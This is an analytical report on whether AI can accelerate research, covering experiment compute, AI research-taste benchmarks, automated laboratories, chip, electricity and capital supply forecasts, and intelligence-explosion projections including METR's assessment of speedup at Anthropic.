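Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Douglas warns that a change that helps a small model can hurt a large one, so researchers eventually have to test the change at full size.

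Forethought also points out that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer frontier-sized experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that it is weaker evidence about a fixed stock of chips, because total compute grew quickly throughout that decade. Forethought accepts that researchers may have been picking the easy discoveries at each new scale. It put the chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year at 10% to 40%.

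More compute doesn't always help. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave an AI research agent faster chips, and automated reviewers scored its papers slightly lower (4.26, down from 4.51). The agent's weakness was designing experiments, which faster chips didn't fix.

### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight AI research problems. Each model or human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 for up to 40 hours. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

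Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If this carried over to other research, better choices would soon save more than any laboratory could gain by buying equipment. But the models mainly reached a good result sooner, and their final results doubled relative to the experts' only every 14.6 months.

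Using AI models to do the thinking costs much less than hiring an expert, but not less than running small experiments. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. At most $100 of the $282 paid for the chip that ran the experiments, and the rest paid for AI models. On projects this small, copies of AI researchers do compete with experiments for chips.

Extra thinking may still be worth the money. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the older Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient for 53% more money, although the interval includes the possibility of no gain. Thinking can help by predicting results, because a researcher who already knows an experiment's outcome can skip it. In a test of predicting the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of a simple guess and the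 best accuracy that random variation allows.

These tasks were unusually convenient because they came with a fast, accurate score and the models did not have to choose the research problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. A biologist choosing among month-long experiments would get far less feedback than the models did. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component.

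Simulation can sometimes replace experiments altogether. Inference Magazine gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which can bypass the slow process of growing crystals and examining them with x-rays. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of earlier x-ray results, and many fields have no such collection.

Where a good simulation exists, AI labor can become the bottleneck again. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that searched for porous materials. Its 80 simulated tests took less than five minutes in total, while the session took 80 minutes and cost $11.44 in model use. In another search, however, the simulations took almost five hours of chip time and the agent's cost was negligible.

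### Automated laboratories

Inference Magazine estimates that running ten times as many biomedical experiments by hand would take about 1.4 million medical scientists in the United States, up from 146,000. They would also need new buildings. Robots could do some of this work instead.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, turns it into instructions for robots, and uses the result to choose the next one. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials this way around the clock. It works through rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. People also improve the machines, set the direction of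 research and decide what to test next.

More experiments do not guarantee more discoveries. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. The journal later corrected the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, about 200 a day, with little human intervention, according to R&D World. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that this cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the best earlier method and raised the protein yield by 27%. The new cost of $422 per gram covers making the protein but not running the laboratory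 that found the recipe. The project suited automation well because the robots could repeat one kind of reaction many times and measure the result directly.

Later systems take on more of the reasoning. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (September 2026) describes a Swedish robot scientist that identifies its own research questions about baker's yeast, proposes experiments and evaluates the results. Google's agent, described in 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In one round, it wrongly concluded that it had found a better molecule. After a control experiment exposed the mistake, it changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

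Before each step, Google's software checks a digital model of the workbench for problems such as collisions or incompatible containers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people. Google still has scientists review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robot. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues also set limits within which their chemistry agent could submit measurements, interpret them and flag failed experiments.

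Automated laboratories make instruments more productive, but are expensive themselves. According to Inference Magazine, universities have little reason to invest in them because robots cost a lot, the returns are uncertain and academic salaries are low. We know of no published cost per experiment that includes the robots, the building and the staff, so we cannot say how much automation lowers the total cost of laboratory work.

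### Novices in a real laboratory

Most laboratories still rely on human hands, so AI also has to help people do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

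The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

Some other results favored AI. In the cell-culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group finished about six days earlier and got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

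The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

In the trial, high scores on biology tests did not translate into a large gain in laboratory work. Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to conclude that AI was useless. The data are compatible with anything from a 76% fall in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold rise.

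It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already know the techniques and might benefit more from help with planning and analysis. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences and materials, and an agent that controls robots does not need to teach anyone to use a pipette, but neither change would make cells grow faster. Measuring the effect of current systems would take a new trial, preferably one that includes experienced researchers.

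## Supply forecasts: chips, electricity and capital

Without gains in software, AI labor can grow only as fast as the supply of working chips. More chips require more factories to make them, more electricity to run them and more money to pay for both.

### How fast computing power is growing

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity of the world's AI chips | 3.3-fold (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1) | Since 2022 |
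| Capacity sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Capacity sold each quarter | About 6-fold | 2023 |
| Compute used for a leading training run | 5-fold (90% interval: 4 to 6) | Since 2020 |

The interval for total capacity comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the 3.3-fold trend is a fit to quarterly sales. The 2023 surge raises the trend above 2.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 32,000 H100-class chips in the last quarter of 2022 and about 422,000 a year later.

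The world's total AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia releases its next generation of chips, Rubin. Google's chips show no such lull, since the total computing power of those shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

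Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips. In 2025, a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. If runs grow fivefold a year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 100% in a little over five years. A single developer with 12% of the world's capacity, roughly OpenAI's share, would need all of it for one run after about two years, unless its share grew.

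### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, Google and others design AI chips, but TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them. It etches the processors onto silicon wafers with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts each processor next to its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out that production grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

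Packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that memory will remain the bottleneck through 2027.

Some of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for American chips in 2025 was available because US export controls had ended sales to China, previously a major buyer. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks there in December 2024 alone. By 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon were using over 90% of the world's HBM by value, according to Epoch AI, so they can take little more from other buyers. Newer chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200, so the same amount of memory supplies only about half as many B300s.

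SK Hynix can ship less than half of the HBM customers request, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). "Sold out" in the title includes orders still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover just over half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, as Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) also reports.

The company has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect a shortage sign long contracts at high prices. Its operating profit was 80% of revenue in the third quarter, which gives all three memory makers a strong reason to build factories. In earlier cycles, memory makers responded to high prices by building too much, and prices collapsed. A repeat would hurt them but make AI chips cheaper.

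New factories take years, however. SK Hynix's plant in Indiana will open its cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and reach volume production in the third quarter of 2029, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The company has moved up the schedule for its factories in Yongin, South Korea, by 12 years but still expects to fall short of demand, according to Wang's *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (2026).

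Chip designers can stretch the memory supply in the meantime. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia lowered the memory speed it requires for Rubin by 13% so that more of the memory suppliers make will qualify. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

Output can grow quickly even during a shortage. Capacity sold grew about 2.5-fold a year through both the packaging and memory shortages. Chip manufacturing therefore limits how fast capacity can grow over the next two or three years, but it sets no lasting limit, because manufacturers can keep adding factories.

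Processors could become the next bottleneck. The four designers used about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, and phones and computers used most of the rest. AI companies can get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. Performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power requires about 1.6 times as many chips each year. If each chip used the same wafer area and total wafer output stayed flat, AI would need every advanced wafer after about five years. Supply will tighten sooner for TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which Rubin will use.

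TSMC is expanding quickly to prevent this. It plans to invest $60 to $64 billion in 2026, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of its October call with investors. It will start production at another 3-nanometer plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. TSMC has built its second Arizona plant, is now installing the equipment, and expects to start production there in the third quarter of 2027.

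### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC plans 13 more plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of its new plants will be in Taiwan. A war, blockade or major earthquake there could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. Huawei uses a separate supply chain in China but made only about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Existing chips outside Taiwan would keep working. But if total capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, a one-year halt would leave it 60% lower than expected. The loss would be much larger if the factories were destroyed, because companies would have to rebuild them and train new staff. Plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany reduce this risk only gradually.

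### Electricity

Data centers use about twice as much power as the chips inside them. The world's AI chips needed just over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, so their data centers used about 20 gigawatts, or 0.6% of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts that the world generates on average. AI uses a few percent of all electricity in the United States, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

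Each generation of chips does more computation per watt. Epoch AI puts the improvement at about 40% a year, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is 29% a year. At these rates, if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the electricity it needs grows 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year.

A one-gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI. Most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028 must therefore be under construction now or start soon. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two and a half times the current record.

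The wait for a grid connection has delayed many projects, so some companies generate their own power, usually from natural gas. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

Companies can afford expensive electricity because it is a small part of a data center's total cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, or $42.5 billion over five years. Doubling the operating cost, which includes more than electricity, would raise that total by about 11%.

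Data centers could also use the existing grid better. Power companies build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and have spare capacity the rest of the time. If data centers partly shut down during those peaks, reducing their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts. Ostrovsky notes that this is technically difficult, since otherwise operators would already be doing it.

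Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and opponents won nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Companies can move a rejected project to another town, so these votes mostly cause delays. Statewide bans would be a bigger obstacle, particularly in states with plenty of power.

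So far, electricity shortages have delayed individual sites more than they have limited the world's total computing power for AI. That could change before 2030. If sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 40% a year, AI will need about 70 gigawatts at the end of 2027, 125 at the end of 2028 and 400 at the end of 2030. Four hundred gigawatts is more than a tenth of the electricity the world generates today.

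Most forecasts are far lower. Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends continue. The Information cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts for data centers by 2030. AI would pass that level in 2029 on the 2.5-fold path. In 2025, the International Energy Agency forecast that all data centers, including those that do not run AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Unless power companies build much more than these forecasts assume, growth in computing power will slow.

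Unlike chip manufacturing, electricity limits how many chips can run at once, because every chip needs power for as long as it operates. New power plants raise that limit. With a fixed power supply, companies could still increase computing power by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, but by at most 29% to 40% a year at current rates of improvement.

### Capital

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives their latest plans:

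| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |
| Total | Up to about $740 billion |

This is an increase of about 80% in one year, though not all of the money goes to AI. Together with Oracle, the four companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it is not a forecast of spending in the next few years.

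The companies used to pay for this mostly from their profits, but Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash their operations generate. In June, Epoch AI projected that the same would be true of the five companies combined in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and investors.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that lenders are willing to finance AI compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Its partners have since raised nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and buildings. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt with the lease payments.

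Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last. Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing this way by the end of 2028. At $38 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $760 billion.

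This is good evidence that a fast-growing AI company can borrow far more than it earns, but the lenders relied heavily on guarantees from suppliers. Google, which backs the building leases, and Broadcom both earn money from AI. If demand for AI fell, they could lose income just when they had to pay for Anthropic's leases, which would weaken the guarantees.

Epoch AI also published its analysis in August, before AI shares fell. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors worried about the returns on AI spending and whether companies could finance it. Lower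 share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling stock, and could make lenders more cautious.

A loss of funding would take time to affect computing power, because companies have already ordered chips and started building, and a large site takes two years to build. If funding stopped at the end of 2026, most of the capacity lost would have opened in 2028 or later.

Even if investors stay confident, spending cannot grow at this pace for long. Chips give about 49% more computing power per dollar each year, so increasing computing power 2.5-fold a year requires spending to rise about 68% a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. If that investment grew 68% a year, it would reach about 10% of US output in early 2030.

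Whether investors would pay for that depends on revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, so a much larger buildout could still be profitable. But no industry can increase its share of the economy forever. Once spending on chips grows only as fast as the economy, growth in annual sales of computing power slows to about 1.5-fold a year. Capital is therefore the limit most likely to slow growth permanently, though a loss of investor confidence could slow it at any time.

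### Forecasts for 2030

*AI in 2030*, a report Epoch AI wrote for Google DeepMind in September 2025, forecasts that total computing capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year through 2030. It also forecasts that the largest training runs will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI considers a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy the most plausible causes of a slowdown. It adds that growth could speed up if AI automates much of research and development.

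More pessimistic forecasts put more weight on limits to electricity or capital. The Information argues that capital has become the main bottleneck, because McKinsey's 156 gigawatts would require nearly $7 trillion. The next table shows the growth in the world's total AI computing capacity that such assumptions imply.

| Assumption | Growth from end of 2025 to end of 2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
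| The trend since 2022 continues | 390-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year | 110-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Epoch AI's 2025 forecast | 64-fold | 2.3-fold |
| AI uses all of McKinsey's 156 gigawatts | 28- to 42-fold | 1.9- to 2.1-fold |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level | 23-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Spending halves in 2027 and stays there | 13-fold | 1.7-fold |

The last two rows assume that capacity sold grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year after that. Capacity then grows 13-fold even if spending halves, because each year's chips are better and most of the older ones keep running. A crash would therefore slow the growth of AI computing without reversing it.

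Chips may improve more slowly, however. Since the early 2010s, computing power per dollar has grown about 32% a year, doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, capacity would grow 17-fold instead of 23-fold if spending stayed at its 2026 level. Part of the past improvement came from faster, less precise arithmetic. AI chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI thinks there is little room to go lower.

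### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasts based on long-run trends have mostly been too low so far. Epoch AI forecast 2.3-fold growth, and months later the world's capacity finished a year in which it tripled. *AI in 2030* projected that AI data centers would use 1.2% of the world's electricity by 2030. At the current rate of growth, their power capacity will reach that share around the start of 2027, although they do not always run at full power.

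*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the largest AI systems was doubling every nine months. The largest system in February 2025 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the largest site would have had about 1 million by November 2026, but it actually had 1.5 million.

Spending has been more predictable. By June 2026, the largest technology companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Stewart reports that this increase was in line with Epoch AI's earlier projection.

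Extrapolating from a boom would have been much less accurate. If sales of computing power had kept growing sixfold each year after 2023, they would have risen 36-fold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI measured growth of 2.5-fold a year, so they rose only about sixfold over that period.

This record gives some reason to trust the middle rows of the table, but it covers years when the largest companies could pay for growth from their own income and AI used well under 1% of the world's electricity. Neither condition will hold for the rest of the decade if growth continues at 2.5-fold a year.

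## Projections: how long research input can keep growing exponentially

Growth in AI research labor comes from several sources that add up when each is measured in log points:

growth of AI research labor = growth of chip spending + growth of chip price-performance + growth of software efficiency + growth of science's share − growth of compute used per human-equivalent hour

Software efficiency rises when the same work takes less compute. Compute per hour of work rises when laboratories choose larger models or longer reasoning. The values below come from evidence on prices, usage and supply, except those for compute per hour, which are assumptions.

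| Log points a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip spending | 3 (grows 3%) | 52 (68%) | 59 (80%) |
| Chip price-performance | 28 (32%) | 40 (49%) | 51 (66%) |
| Software efficiency | 41 (1.5-fold) | 110 (3-fold) | 195 (7-fold) |
| Science's share | −46 (1% to 0.25% in three years) | 0 | 46 (1% to 4% in three years) |
| Compute per hour of work | −69 (doubles) | −41 (1.5-fold) | 0 |
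| Total | −43 | 161 | 351 |
| AI research labor | Falls 35% | Grows 5-fold | Grows 33-fold |

Growth of 4.5% a year in research input sustained past progress. Fivefold yearly growth would sustain progress about 37 times as fast if AI supplied nearly all research labor and could do every task.

The five terms are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. If they vary independently, the range narrows to roughly 1.8- to 14-fold a year, which would sustain 14 to 60 times the past rate. Software efficiency is the largest source of uncertainty in both directions.

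### MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection

MacAskill and Moorhouse made a similar calculation in 2025. Training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, so "effective training compute" grew more than tenfold a year. They assumed developers could turn all of this growth into a tenfold yearly cut in the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability. With inference compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of AI researchers would grow 25-fold a year.

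They also projected growth for the decade after AI matches human researchers:

| Growth per year | 2025 trend | After parity, conservative | After parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5-fold | None | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Inference compute | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research labor | At least 25-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |

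The 2025 trend has been described as 600 times faster than the 4% yearly growth in human research, but in log points it was about 82 times as fast.

The weakest step is the assumption that the number of AI copies grows in proportion to effective training compute. The paper itself notes that, under the Chinchilla rule, halving the cost of running a model takes four times as much effective training compute. A tenfold gain in training would then allow only 3.2 times as many copies, and total growth would be about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. The paper favors the higher rate partly because the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell 500-fold in under three years, but better chips and lower profit margins contributed to that fall.

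Developers can also use training gains to make models more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is often worth more than extra copies, and give the example of Garry Kasparov, who in 1999 won a chess game against tens of thousands of people voting on each move. A more capable model is worth more on tasks that no number of weaker copies could do, but it may add little on tasks that current models already do well. Multiplying capability by the number of copies can therefore overstate or understate research labor, depending on the task.

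Newer data support growth of about tenfold a year in the number of AI copies. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year and algorithms have improved threefold a year, which under the square-root rule gives 3.9 times as many copies per chip each year. Prices of open-weight models imply about three times as many. With computing capacity growing 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, the number of copies grows 7.5- to 13-fold a year, before accounting for any increase in compute per hour of work.

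This correction does not overturn their main claim, that AI will probably bring a century of progress in a decade once it matches human researchers. They raise the required growth in research input from roughly 600-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. Their conservative scenario gives a ten-million-fold rise in AI research labor and more than 300 years of progress.

Applying the square-root rule to that scenario reduces the rise to 100,000-fold, or 3.2-fold a year. In the standard model of idea production with λ at 3/4, the decade still produces almost 200 years' worth of past progress. This falls to about 120 years if labor has a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs grow only 4.5% a year. The claim depends much more on whether AI can do nearly all research tasks and how long the growth lasts than on these adjustments.

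### The spending limit

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest roughly $740 billion in 2026, or about 0.6% of world output. Some of this is not for AI, but other companies also buy AI chips. If spending cannot exceed 5% of world output, it can rise about 8.3-fold relative to the economy, or three doublings.

If spending grows 68% a year and the world economy grows 3%, spending would reach the assumed 5% limit in a little over four years, around the end of 2030. The date is not very sensitive to the choice of limit. A 10% limit would add only 1.4 years, and spending would reach a 2% limit in two and a half years. Electricity could slow growth sooner.

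Revenue has been growing fast enough to support more spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. That rate cannot last long either, because it would take OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue from $105 billion to $54 trillion in three years, more than 40% of world output today.

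Once chip spending grows only as fast as the economy, sales of computing power grow about 1.5-fold a year as long as chips keep improving. The next table removes one source of growth at a time from the middle case, again assuming that AI can do every research task.

| Stage | Yearly growth in AI research labor | Progress it sustains, relative to the past |
|---|---|---|
| Spending grows 68% a year | 5-fold | 37 times |
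| Spending grows with the economy | 3.1-fold | 25 times |
| Software efficiency and compute per hour also stop changing | 1.5-fold | 10 times |
| Chip price-performance also stops improving | 3% | 0.7 times |

Once spending reached its limit, better chips alone would sustain about ten times the past rate of progress. Without better chips, AI research labor would grow too slowly to sustain even the past rate. Chip price-performance has improved for decades, but keeping up Moore's Law has taken more and more researchers, so the improvement could slow if research input grows more slowly.

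Growth therefore depends on when AI reaches parity with human researchers. If parity came at the end of 2026, annual sales of computing power could rise about 600-fold over the next decade, not far from the 1,000-fold rise in inference compute in MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario. If parity came after spending had reached its limit, sales would rise only about 74-fold in a decade. Installed capacity would grow somewhat faster than sales for the first few years, because it would still be catching up with earlier sales growth.

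Faster economic growth would loosen the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI and robots will eventually build factories with little human labor. In one of their simplified examples, the number of automated factories doubles about every two and a half years. If the whole economy grew at that rate, chip spending could grow 32% a year without taking a larger share of output, and sales of computing power could nearly double every year. But this would require robots that can do almost all physical work, which do not exist yet.

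### The software feedback loop

Better software comes from research, so AI labor can speed it up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers AI that can do all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Its discoveries would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then improve the software again. If each round came faster than the last, Eth and Davidson would call the result a software intelligence explosion.

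Most feedback loops of this kind die out. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier released in 1959. It helped Xerox's employees work faster on the next photocopier, but the effect was tiny and soon faded.

The idea production function can show when the loop would accelerate. If software efficiency E replaces the stock of knowledge, the growth rate of E is proportional to S^λ × E^(−β), where S is research input. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, S rises in proportion to E. The growth rate of E is then proportional to E^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. When E grows at a constant rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of E divided by the growth rate of S, so past data can provide an estimate of λ/β.

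Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, or quadruples every year. This estimate falls between a doubling time of eight months for training efficiency and one of roughly four months for the cost-efficiency of running models. They find that the number of human researchers probably grew more slowly than software efficiency, which puts λ/β above 1.

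However, experiments also need compute, and AI companies had more of it every year. Suppose the number of researchers grew 1.5-fold a year, experimental compute grew threefold, and both mattered equally. Research input would then have grown 2.1-fold a year, and λ/β would be about 1.85. If the supply of chips were fixed, only the labor half of the input could grow. The effective ratio would fall to 0.92, slightly too low for the loop to accelerate. These growth rates are invented, but they show that whether the loop accelerates can depend on how important experiments are.

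*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports similarly uncertain simulation results, with the loop accelerating in 49% of runs. Acceleration requires AI to take over new tasks quickly and to become more efficient at tasks it already does, and rapid progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. The paper estimates that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, while efficiency gains are close to the threshold for acceleration. Uncertainty about efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

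Some algorithms help only in large training runs, which would weaken a software feedback loop that had no new chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be slight. He argues that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so training runs grow too little between measurements to inflate the estimates much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

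The loop would also stop eventually. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. If software closed that gap, the same chips could run about 316 times as many copies under the square-root rule. A 316-fold rise in research input equals about 130 years of growth at 4.5% a year. Other sciences could therefore gain a great deal from a software explosion even if it ended quickly, as long as AI could do their research too.

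### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on the loop comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

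The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative.

In response, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will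 beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their methods give different dates. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026.

The same group had expected much slower progress only a few months earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. They have no firm explanation for the error. Their forecast moved this far because of one heavily redacted report, so it could move back just as quickly.

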